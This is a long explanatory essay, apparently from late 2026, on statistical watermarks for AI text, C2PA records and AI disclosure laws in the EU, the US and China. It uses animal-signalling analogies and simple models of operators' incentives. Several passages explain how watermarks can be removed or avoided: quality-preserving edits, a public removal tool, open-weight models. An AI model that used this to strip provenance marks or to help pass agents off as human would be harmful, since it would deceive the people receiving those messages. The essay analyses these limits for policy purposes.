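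Suppose every word in a text of n words is a choice between two equally likely candidates. The total is then 0.5n higher on average than for ordinary text, whose total has a standard deviation of √n. The strength of the signal in standard deviations is

0.5n / √n = 0.5√n

If only one word in five offers such a choice, the signal falls to 0.1√n. The last column of the table shows the share of watermarked texts a detector would catch if it wrongly flagged one ordinary text in 1,000.

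| Length | Words that offer a choice | Signal | Watermarked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 words | All | 2 | 6% |
| 100 words | All | 5 | 93% |
| 100 words | One in five | 1 | 1% |
| 2,500 words | One in five | 5 | 96% |

When there are a fifth as many choices, the detector needs 25 times as much text for the same signal. Aaronson told AXRP that he had proved a general version, in which the required length grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, a measure of how open each word choice is. He reported that a prototype needed a few hundred tokens in practice.

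Chat messages therefore carry very little signal. A witness in a five-minute Turing test types about 20 tokens, which would give a signal of only 2.2 even if every token were a free choice. Factual text also carries little. A list of the first 200 prime numbers leaves almost no room for a watermark, and an agent that fills in a form with a name and a date leaves no usable mark.

A receiver can detect a text watermark more reliably by combining messages. A dating site that stores everything an account has written may have thousands of words to test, while each person the account writes to sees only a few lines. Text watermarks are therefore more useful to platforms than to individuals.

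The detector could also do better by counting only the words that were free choices. In the third row of the table, ignoring the 80 forced words would raise the signal from 1 to 2.2. But identifying forced words requires the model's probabilities, and Fernandez and colleagues found that tests using those probabilities lose their advantage once someone edits the text.

### Green lists and tournaments

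Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a method in which software uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list before each new word. In the simplest version, the model may write only green words. If half the vocabulary is green, a human has a one in two chance of avoiding red at each word, and about a one in a million chance of avoiding it for 20 words in a row. However, this version can damage the text, for example by preventing the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

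The gentler version only makes green words more likely. With the setting that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used in their main example, a green word that would otherwise be as likely as a red one wins 88% of the time. But if the red word has a probability of 99%, it still wins 93% of the time. To check a text of T words, the detector counts the green ones, G, and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

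where γ is the green share of the vocabulary. In one 36-token passage, chance would have produced 9 green tokens and the detector found 28. The probability of that happening by accident is about 6 in 100 trillion.

Aaronson's method changes how the software picks a word from the model's probabilities, but not the probabilities themselves. A green list does alter them, so a stronger watermark can make the text worse, though the loss in quality can be small. When Fernandez and colleagues tested a small Llama model on six benchmarks, its average score was 20.5% without a watermark, about the same with Aaronson's method and about 19% with green lists.

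SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, chooses each word by a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with three rounds. The software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. It pairs them off, uses the key to give each word a score of 0 or 1, and keeps the higher-scoring word in each pair, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with the four winners and then with the remaining two, using new scores each round. The detector checks whether the words in a text score higher than they would by chance.

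A tournament with two candidates in each match preserves the model's probabilities on average, as Aaronson's rule does. Larger matches leave a stronger mark but can reduce quality. Dathathri and colleagues normally used 30 rounds, and they detected more watermarked responses than with Aaronson's method at the same text length. The advantage was greatest when the model had few plausible next words to choose from. In their comparison of about 20 million marked and unmarked responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, the shares of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by no more than 0.02%.

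All three methods depend on the model having more than one plausible next word to choose from. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human ratings can reduce variety further. This training also produces many of the stylistic tells in AI prose, so it may make text easier to recognise by its style but harder to watermark.

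### False alarms and what a mark can establish

A watermark has a major advantage over a detector that looks at style, because the developer can calculate the false-positive rate instead of estimating it from samples of human writing. A watermark is also no more likely to wrongly flag someone whose prose sounds like AI than anyone else. Dathathri and colleagues found that one watermark, SynthID-Text, performed consistently across languages, whereas style detectors do badly in languages they were not trained on.

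However, when Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia passages with ten different keys, they found that the usual formula greatly underestimated false alarms. The formula treats every word as new evidence, even though the same sequence of words always gets the same score. One ordinary passage repeated the same formatting so often that the formula gave its score a probability of 10⁻²¹ of occurring by chance. When the detector counted each sequence only once, false alarms almost always matched the predictions, even at very low rates.

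Making each r depend on more preceding words reduces repetition but makes the watermark more fragile, because changing one word affects the scores of several later ones. When Fernandez and colleagues changed 30% of the tokens at random, detection with Aaronson's method fell from 66% to 20% if r depended on one preceding token, and from 71% to 6% if it depended on four.

Even a correct detection doesn't show that an agent sent the message. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a mark shows only that its model Claude was probably involved at some point. Proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for a detector to find the mark, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. A letter that someone wrote in Finnish and had Claude translate into English would therefore give the same detection result as a message from an undisclosed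 agent. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns of a similar problem for companies that use Claude to tidy up press releases written by people.

Watermarks therefore indicate whether AI helped produce the words, but receivers usually want to know whether they are dealing with a human. A receiver that refuses all marked text will turn away more people as more of them use AI to translate or rewrite their messages.

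Each developer also has its own key, so a receiver checking for every marked model needs access to every developer's detector. If it runs ten detectors and each wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, about 1% of human texts will fail at least one.

### Why no watermark can stop everyone

A strong watermark is one that nobody with realistic computing power can remove without making the text noticeably worse. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

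The first assumption is that the attacker can judge how well a text answers the original request. The second is that the attacker can make small changes with a reasonable chance of preserving that quality, and that a series of such changes can reach the wide range of other good responses. If both hold, an efficient attacker can almost always obtain a response that is at least as good and has no detectable watermark, even without knowing the key or the type of watermark.

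The result covers more than paraphrasing, because the new text doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. A new essay, for example, only has to deserve the same grade. The assumptions are plausible. Judging a text is often easier than writing it, and *Watermarks in the Sand* argues that progress in AI will make both assumptions easier to satisfy. The second assumption fails if a request has only one good answer, but then the model has no choice of words and so can't add a watermark.

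A watermark that survives copying and light editing can still make impersonation take more work, since the theorem doesn't show that removing a mark is worth the effort. *Watermarks in the Sand* acknowledges that weaker watermarks are useful in this way. Operators can also use a model that never adds a mark, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

### Who marks text in late 2026

Anthropic announced Claude's watermark on 14 August 2026 to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text and contains nothing that identifies the user. Anthropic applies it worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit it to one region. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users cannot turn it off.

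By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a customer changes certain settings. Anthropic's detector is still in private preview, and most people who receive a suspicious message cannot apply to use it. Applications are open to regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some companies that have to check their own output.

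In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had had a working watermark for ChatGPT text for about a year but was divided over releasing it. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a watermark for text from ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex. It would arrive in the EU over the following weeks, according to *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026). *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that customers elsewhere who build products on OpenAI's models can choose to switch it on, and that editing weakened the watermark in OpenAI's own tests. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) quotes The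 Verge as saying that the method is called textGrain and that OpenAI rates it at least as highly as SynthID-Text. Researchers will get access to the detector first. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

Google was already watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot when Dathathri and colleagues published their method in 2024. Google has also signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, along with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

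If anyone could run a watermark detector, Aaronson told AXRP, an operator could keep changing a text until the detector no longer flagged it. Publishing the key would also let people add the mark to text the AI had not written, which could make a real person's message look like a machine's. These are reasons to keep detectors private, but a receiver gets no evidence from a watermark they can't check, so in late 2026 text watermarks don't raise an ordinary reader's d'.

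### Signed records attached to files

For images and other files, developers also use a standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When Claude produces an image in a supported format, the software attaches a cryptographically signed note indicating that Claude made or processed it. Camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same standard to record where an image came from. Anyone can read the note with a suitable tool, and Anthropic offers a free one for its own files.

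A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a statistical score, but the record is easy to lose because it is separate from the picture. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploading a file, changing its format, resizing it or taking a screenshot can remove or break the record. People do these things every day without meaning to hide anything. For example, a dating site that resizes profile photos might remove the record from every AI-generated portrait its members upload.

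OpenAI therefore also adds a SynthID watermark to the image itself, so that some evidence may remain if the record is lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that the company extended SynthID to supported audio in July 2026. Anyone can use OpenAI's tool to check supported images and audio for these marks. This makes it more useful to ordinary receivers than a private text detector, but it covers only OpenAI's output.

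### Selection for unmarked agents

Nothing in nature closely resembles a watermark. But if a breeder put a spot of dye on each of their hoverflies and birds learned to eat the dyed ones, undyed flies from elsewhere would survive better and soon make up most of the population. Watermarks should likewise lead operators to favour agents built on unmarked AI models, but only if receivers act on the marks.

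We can estimate when switching pays. As before, receivers accept an agent with probability a, and each success brings in b. Of the marked agents that receivers would otherwise accept, let s be the share they catch by the mark. Let e be the extra cost per attempt of using an unmarked model. The mark then costs the operator asb per attempt on average, so switching pays if

asb > e

In the online surveys, a success brings in about $1.50 and an attempt costs about $0.05. If receivers would otherwise accept half of the agents and catch half of those by their watermark, the mark costs the operator about 37 cents per attempt. The operator would then prefer an unmarked model unless it were more than eight times as expensive to run. If receivers catch only 1% of the agents they would otherwise accept, the loss is less than a cent, and even a minor inconvenience could keep the operator from switching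 to an unmarked model. Like tells, marks should therefore last on impersonating agents while few receivers check for them and disappear once many do.

Watermarks could also help identify operators. Fernandez and colleagues showed that a watermark can carry a code for each user. With 1,000 simulated users, they traced between 51% and 59% of unedited texts to the right user while limiting false alarms to one in a million. This would make it easier to punish an operator who used a marked model, but it would also give that operator a stronger reason to choose an unmarked one.

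The evidence suggests that e is small. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and the watermarks described here are part of the surrounding software, which the operator controls. Aaronson told AXRP that he did not know how to build a mark into the model itself that users couldn't remove. Dathathri and colleagues also name open models as a limitation. In September 2026, the European Commission's list of companies that had signed the code on marking did not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which all release open-weight models. A company can mark its output without signing, but it cannot force people who download its models to mark theirs.

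Operators can avoid a watermark by switching to an open-weight model without making their agents much less convincing. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, when given a persona, was judged to be the human in more than half of its games. Some operators don't need to switch, because OpenAI's watermark is optional for customers who build their own agents outside its apps.

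We have no direct evidence that operators have switched because of watermarks, and we should not expect much yet. Most receivers cannot check text for a mark, so there is little selection against marked agents.

### What people infer from a missing mark

Suppose a website receives 1,000 long messages from humans and 1,000 from agents, 80% of the agent messages come from marked models, and the detector finds 93% of the marks. It flags 744 agent messages. Humans wrote 80% of the remaining 1,256, so a missing mark is useful evidence that a message is human. If operators move to unmarked models until only 10% of agent messages carry a mark, the detector flags 93 of them, and humans wrote only 52% of the rest. A website that still treated unmarked messages as human would accept 907 of the 1,000 agent messages.

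The detector works equally well in both cases, but the share of agents without a mark changes, and the website can't see that share. A receiver that learned to trust unmarked messages in the early period could therefore keep trusting them long after doing so had become dangerous.

Research on fact-checking suggests that people make a similar mistake. In 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that when only some false headlines carried a warning, readers judged the other false headlines slightly more accurate than readers who saw no warnings did. They called this the implied truth effect. Those warnings were visible and concerned whether a story was true, so we can't assume the effect would be equally large for AI marks. It is most likely to matter where people see labels on some content or use a public checking tool. Someone who uploads a screenshot of an AI-generated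 portrait and finds no mark may wrongly conclude that the person in it is real.

Developers warn against this reading. Anthropic lists many innocent reasons for a missing mark, including a short passage, heavy editing, an older model and a re-saved file. These reasons would remain even if every developer added marks.

### Operators who never try to hide

A common reply is that most operators will not bother to avoid watermarks. A furniture shop that buys a sales bot probably wants it to answer customers' questions and has never considered which models are watermarked. Aaronson suggested that watermarking could become standard among responsible companies if it proved cheap and effective without making the text worse, much as the major search engines respect a website's request not to be indexed.

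AI-written prose and AI agents' pointer movements still contain tells, which supports this reply. But most of the people behind those texts and agents have had little to lose from detection, and nobody knows how many would try to avoid a watermark that regularly cost them money.

Catching only the careless operators would still help a great deal at first. In the example above, the detector reduces agents' share of the remaining messages from 50% to about 20%. If d' is 1 and the stakes are equal, the receiver can then lower its threshold for these messages and accept 97% of humans instead of 69%. It also accepts fewer agents, about 210 instead of about 310. This assumes that humans' messages carry no marks.

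The benefit shrinks if anyone can add more unmarked agents. The receiver now accepts about 81% of unmarked agents instead of 31%, so impersonation is more profitable. Operators will add more unmarked agents until the acceptance rate falls back to the cost ratio, k/b. After that, the watermark helps humans only to the extent that unmarked agents cost more to run or are less convincing than marked ones. At d' = 1 and the survey cost ratio of 0.033, the receiver accepts about 20% of humans. If avoiding the watermark doubled the cost of an attempt, the receiver would accept about 31%.

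The operators who use unmarked models would be those with the most to gain from deception. A shop's sales bot might stay marked for years, but a fraudster who can earn thousands of dollars from one victim has a strong reason to pay for an unmarked model.

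## Laws that require AI to be disclosed

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to say or mark that something is AI. It requires the developer or operator to reveal what an agent is, so the receiver doesn't have to work it out from tells or watermarks. An agent that says it is an AI is no longer a mimic, and people need no skill to recognise it. But people may refuse to deal with an agent that discloses this, so operators can gain by staying silent. Some animals have a similar incentive to deceive because their signals are easy to fake.

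### Wasps that attack false badges

Female paper wasps of the species *Polistes dominula* have yellow faces, often with black markings. In some populations, wasps with more broken-up markings tend to be larger and win more fights, so a wasp can judge a stranger's strength from its face. The markings seem to take few resources to grow, which raises the question of why weak wasps don't have them too.

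In *A socially enforced signal of quality in a paper wasp*, Tibbetts and Dale (2004) painted the faces of some wasps and staged contests between strangers. Winners were considerably more aggressive toward losers whose painted faces exaggerated their strength than toward losers whose paint left the pattern unchanged.

*Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior* (Tibbetts and Izzo, 2010) tested whether the winners were reacting to the face alone or to a difference between the face and the wasp's behaviour. Tibbetts and Izzo ran 81 two-hour contests after giving some wasps a stronger face, some a hormone-like chemical that made them behave more dominantly, and some both. Wasps with only a stronger face received more aggression than any other group. Wasps with both changes received no more than untreated ones, so the mismatch provoked the attacks.

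This suggests that customers won't reliably police undisclosed agents. An agent that claims to be human and talks like one shows no mismatch between its claim and its behavior. Customers also have less reason to investigate than wasps do. A wasp that keeps fighting a bluffer can win a higher rank, as Tibbetts and Izzo explain, but a customer who exposes a sales bot gains almost nothing. Even wasps accept a rival's facial markings without testing them when a contest is short and little is at stake.

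A cooperative fish also punishes false signals. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* found that individuals with an artificially darkened facial stripe received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls. The wasp evidence, however, varies by region. Sheehan and Jernigan (2024), in *How does communication evolve?*, consider it strong in North America and mixed in Italy. In Spain, where only about 20% of nest-founding females have black markings, researchers who repeated the American experiments found no sign that the markings were a signal.

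### Why punishment can replace costly signals

Animals with conflicting interests can signal honestly with almost no burden to themselves, as long as sending a false signal would do them enough harm. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) proved this. Biologists had long thought that a signal stays honest only if it is a burden to produce, like a peacock's tail. In the paper's simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its own without harm, but exaggerating is fatal, so every animal signals honestly and none is harmed.

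Punishment can deter false signals, but only if receivers can check the claim. A wasp can test a rival by fighting it, but a peahen can't inspect a male's genes, so she has to rely on a tail that a weak male could not grow. Lachmann and colleagues predict that people will need signals that take a lot of effort or resources to produce in one-off encounters, for claims nobody can check, and when the expected gain from deceit exceeds the loss from punishment. A call from a stranger can meet all three conditions.

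The account of human punishment is described as a sketch. Disclosure also differs from a wasp's badge, which advertises fighting ability. "I am an AI" is an admission, so an operator cheats by leaving it out. People then have to notice that a label is missing, which is harder than checking one they can see.

### When hiding pays

Let H be what an operator gains by hiding that its agent is an AI, q the chance that someone catches and punishes it, and F what it then loses, including fines and lost customers. Disclosing pays better than hiding if

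H < qF

The best-known estimate of H comes from a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019. A Chinese financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, using either human staff or a voice bot. When the bot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers considered the same bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic when it disclosed what it was.

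Suppose a furniture shop's sales bot handles 100,000 chats a year. If the bot poses as human staff, 5% of customers buy something, and the shop makes €50 on each sale. If disclosing that it is a bot cuts sales by 80%, only 1% buy, so hiding it earns the shop an extra €2 per chat, or €200,000 a year.

Under the European rules described below, a small firm can be fined at most 3% of its annual turnover. If the shop's turnover is €10 million, the maximum fine is €300,000, and the chance of punishment would have to exceed two in three each year to make hiding unprofitable. A chain a hundred times larger would gain €20 million from hiding and could be fined €30 million, so deterring it would require the same chance. If disclosure reduced sales by only 8%, the shop would gain €20,000 a year from hiding, and a chance of about 7% would be enough. Losing customers' trust would increase F and lower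 the chance needed in each case.

The condition is much harder to meet for a criminal who uses a cloned voice. Disclosing the AI would ruin the fraud, so H is everything the fraud earns. The criminal already risks prison, and a fine for non-disclosure adds little unless the law also makes the criminal easier to catch.

Penalties can help humans even when some operators keep hiding their agents. If each attempt carries a chance q of a fine F, the cost ratio rises from k/b to (k + qF)/b. In the online surveys, where a success earns $1.50, a one in 10,000 chance of a $1,000 fine would add 10 cents to the expected cost of each attempt and raise the ratio from 0.033 to 0.1. At d' = 1, receivers could then accept about 39% of humans instead of 20%. But if operators respond by making agents more convincing, both d' and q may fall.

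### What disclosure costs now

The 80% drop in sales that Luo and colleagues found is a poor guide to the effect of disclosure today. It comes from scripted calls by one company, and the drop was smaller among customers who had used AI before, a group that is now much larger. It was also smaller when the bot disclosed its identity later in the call.

In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI for their work were trusted less. People whose AI use was exposed by someone else were trusted even less, so those who expect to be exposed have a reason to disclose it themselves. The experiments did not test AI agents that pose as people.

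Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, also in 2025, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the arguments changed their views. If that holds more widely, political campaigners lose little persuasive power by disclosing AI, and the labels do little to protect readers.

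Evidence from 2026 suggests that people in some fields still benefit from hiding their use of AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the law professor Salomé Viljoen describes a tool that the newspaper chain McClatchy uses to turn its reporters' work into additional articles. Managers wanted to publish these under reporters' names, and one said that human bylines showed "authority" to Google and so improved the articles' ranking. Admissions officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were written by AI. Neither case measures how many sales an agent loses today by disclosing that it is an AI, the figure regulators would most need.

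### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, contains the broadest disclosure rules outside China. It distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or offer it under their own name, from deployers, which use one professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count a company that builds a chatbot for its own use as a provider. The rules also cover firms outside the EU that foresee people in the EU using or seeing the output. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

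Providers of AI systems that talk to people must design them to make clear, no later than the start of the first interaction, that the person is dealing with an AI. A sales bot therefore can't wait until the end of a call to disclose this, when doing so would be less likely to lose the sale.

Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers need not tell people they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes. The first exception could become harder to apply as agents improve, because voices that sound obviously artificial today may be replaced by ones that don't.

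The duty to disclose AI applies only to a direct, two-way exchange between an AI and a person, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. It doesn't cover machine-to-machine communication, so an agent that fills in a web form probably doesn't have to tell the website what it is. It also excludes AI that reaches people through a human intermediary, such as a man who pastes a chatbot's replies into a dating site's message box.

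Providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The marks must be as effective and robust as technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art. The duty doesn't cover standard editing or changes that leave the user's material substantially the same. The Commission also excludes source code and very short strings of characters.

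Deployers that use AI to recognise people's emotions or sort them by biometric traits must tell those people. This duty has little to do with impersonation. For example, a call centre that uses software to detect callers' anger must tell them, even if every caller speaks to a human.

Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-generated texts. Deepfakes are realistic AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that could pass as authentic. People must be able to see or hear a deepfake's label without special tools, so a provider's hidden watermark is not enough. If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the deployer can label it in a way that doesn't spoil it.

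Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't need the label if a person has reviewed the substance of the text, not just its spelling, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The duty doesn't cover private messages, because they aren't published.

An individual who makes a deepfake for personal reasons is not a deployer, and neither is a social network that merely hosts it. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require it.

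Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. National authorities handle most enforcement. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output, but the other duties applied to them immediately.

### The code of practice

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help firms meet their duties to mark output and label deepfakes and texts. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that providers who sign it agree to combine signed metadata with hidden watermarks. In return, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the code. Firms that don't sign must show by other means that they comply, and may get more requests for information.

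The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and that about half were small or recently founded companies. Its later list has 95 signatories to the part for providers and 192 to the part for deployers, with some organisations in both. Signatories from outside AI development include Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania.

The code doesn't cover the first duty, the one most directly aimed at agents that pass as people, so providers have to decide for themselves how to tell users they are dealing with an AI. We can also learn little about impersonation from the list of signatories, because an operator that plans to deceive people has no reason to sign.

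### American laws

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 50, but several states have narrower laws. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator that clearly discloses the bot isn't liable. Prosecutors must prove intent to deceive, and the law doesn't cover ordinary telephone calls. Since January 2026, another California law has required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable user could be misled, and it lets injured users sue.

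California's AI Transparency Act came into force on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It requires large AI developers to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting them. A developer that breaks it can owe $5,000 per violation per day. The version enacted in 2024 did not cover text, although Edwards (2026) says the act does in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* She adds that large platforms will have to avoid removing marks from what users post, as far as technically feasible. The EU only encourages platforms to keep the marks.

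Other states have concentrated on advertising. Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose conspicuously when they know an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, meaning a human-like figure generated by software. PYMNTS's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law Raises Compliance Stakes for Advertisers* (2026) reports penalties of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law doesn't let individuals sue, and it exempts audio-only advertisements and many advertisements for films and games. If hiding a synthetic actor earns a campaign more than $1,000, the first fine alone would not deter even an advertiser certain to be caught.

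California passed a similar law in September 2026 that also covers synthetic voices. According to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it, while the advertising industry objected that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech."

Pennsylvania's law, signed in October 2026, covers products as well as people. Advertisers must disclose AI-generated or significantly modified images, video and audio if these create a "false consumer perception about the nature, origin or authenticity" of what they sell. Loeb & Loeb's *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026) says it is unclear exactly what this means. An AI-generated picture of a real sofa might need a label because it isn't a photograph, or only if it makes the sofa look better than it is. In the second case, the advertisement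 is probably illegal already, and a label would not make it legal.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, mostly relies on existing powers. Since 2024, one of its rules has forbidden impersonating a business or government agency, whether the impostor is human or machine. In September 2026 its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said that companies are responsible for what their agents do, as Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. But Ferguson opposed new laws for now, and the FTC had earlier cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson had argued that the FTC should not penalise a developer merely because others could misuse its tool. The EU, by contrast, places its first two duties on developers.

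### China's rules and who can detect a breach

China's rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate content must attach labels people can see or hear and put hidden labels in the file's metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check files for hidden labels and warn viewers about content that is, or appears to be, AI-generated. The rules also forbid maliciously removing labels or providing tools for doing so.

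A duty deters an operator only if someone can find out when the operator breaks it. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each duty works.

| Rule | Who must disclose | To whom | Who is best placed to notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: facing an AI | Provider | The person talking to the AI | A regulator that inspects the system |
| EU: marking output | Provider | Anyone with a detector | A regulator that generates test output |
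| EU: emotion recognition and biometric sorting | Deployer | The people it analyses | The deployer's staff |
| EU: deepfakes and some texts | Deployer | Viewers and readers | Anyone who finds a hidden mark but no visible label |
| California: bots | The person using the bot | The person it talks to | The state, if it gets the operator's records |
| California: AI Transparency Act | Large developer | Anyone with the file | Anyone who tests the developer's output with its free tool |
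| New York and California: synthetic performers | Advertiser | The audience | People who worked on the advertisement |
| Pennsylvania: advertising | Advertiser | Consumers | A buyer who compares the goods with the advertisement |
| China: labelling | Services, platforms and people who post | Viewers and platforms | Platforms that check files |

Regulators can most easily check whether companies comply with the duty to mark output. They can use a company's product, save what it produces and see whether a detector finds the mark. It is much harder to find out whether an unknown caller is an undisclosed agent, because the investigator first has to identify the caller.

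Regulators have better ways than customers to check whether a business with a known address is using AI. An inspector can ask the furniture shop who was working on the night of a particular chat, or demand the software's logs. Inspectors can also run a detector on everything one chat assistant has written. A former employee may tell them about the AI. So q can be high for such a business even if customers are no better than chance at recognising AI.

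### Compliance and enforcement so far

Large developers have taken steps to comply with the duty to mark output, including the text watermarks from Anthropic and OpenAI. Edwards reports that within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. Meyer says he objects to how Claude marks text and does not intend to help fraudsters. According to Edwards, the AI Act doesn't forbid such tools, because its marking duties fall on providers, though Meyer may have broken Anthropic's terms of service.

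There is much less evidence on whether firms obey the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Firms don't have to report how often their agents are disclosed as AI, and customers who never learn that they spoke to an AI can't complain about it. A low number of complaints could therefore mean that firms comply or that they hide their agents well. Regulators would get a better test by contacting a random sample of businesses and then checking their records.

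It is also too early to judge penalties. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026) reported in August that the responsible authorities were still building capacity. The New York law is only six months old, and Pennsylvania's was signed less than two months ago. California's bot law is more than seven years old, but there is little sign that anyone has enforced it. This may be partly because the law requires proof of intent.

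### The dispute over mandates

Viljoen argues that markets can't solve this problem without a mandate. Many customers want human work or a human to talk to, and imitating humans is cheap, so sellers are tempted to pass off AI as human. Customers seldom find out, so they rarely punish such a seller by going elsewhere. Even well-meaning companies may therefore announce a labelling policy for the good publicity and spend too little on enforcing it. Contract law often requires the party that can easily discover a hidden defect to reveal it. Viljoen would apply the same principle to AI, since a company already knows whether its agent is an AI.

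Viljoen argues that the law already helps people learn things they can't taste or see, such as whether food contains genetically modified ingredients. This is a reply to people who say a difference shouldn't matter to customers who can't detect it. The reply is even stronger for agents, because a customer who can't tell a bot from a shop assistant can still lose money by trusting it.

A more serious difficulty is that the low chance of detection, q in the deterrence condition, weakens the mandate as well as the market. Viljoen's argument works best for established businesses, whose records regulators can demand, and much less well for anonymous operators. She also accepts that the American constitution's protection of free speech limits what a mandate can cover. Rules for commercial dealings are easier to defend constitutionally than rules for political speech or entertainment.

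Edwards doubts labelling duties for a different reason. She argues that ordinary people will go along with labels that software adds automatically, but unscrupulous people will evade them, as they did when laws required senders to label spam. As with watermarks, the operators who still hide their use of AI would then mostly be those with the most to gain from deception.

But Edwards also points out that most people don't use dubious tools to remove marks, so marks may keep working in everyday business. She expects consumer authorities to treat a firm's use of a removal tool as strong evidence against it, so hiding the mark could increase the chance of punishment. A mandate can therefore change how ordinary firms, such as furniture shops, behave even if it does little about fraudsters.

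Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, thinks the burden will fall mainly on honest users. A watermark shows only whether AI was used, not how, so people hostile to AI can use it to accuse a writer who only asked for editing help. Masnick also thinks the threat from deepfakes is largely overhyped.

Lachmann and colleagues' theory supports the first part of this objection. Receivers who misread honest signals punish honest signallers by mistake, and harsh punishment makes those mistakes more harmful. The theory also suggests that more precise signals would help. A label that separates "AI wrote this" from "AI corrected this" would expose fewer honest writers to false accusations. Masnick mentions a five-point scale of AI use that makes a similar distinction, but a text watermark cannot convey it.

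The objection is weaker against laws that require telling people they are talking to an AI. Honest people who type their own messages don't have to label anything, and a notice that "you are chatting with an AI" doesn't imply that anyone is dishonest. Masnick's doubts about deepfakes don't settle the matter either, since an undisclosed agent can deceive people in a text chat without any deepfake. Both critics mostly criticize marks on content. The case for requiring sales bots to be disclosed as AI is stronger than the case for those marks, and its main weakness is that regulators may not check for compliance.

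## Credentials for humans and for agents

Superb fairy-wrens can defend against cuckoos without noticing flaws in an imitation. The mother sings to her eggs, and her chicks later beg for food with a call they learned from her before hatching. A cuckoo chick has little chance to learn it. People can protect themselves in a similar way by giving humans a credential that an AI agent can't easily copy.

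### A password learned in the egg

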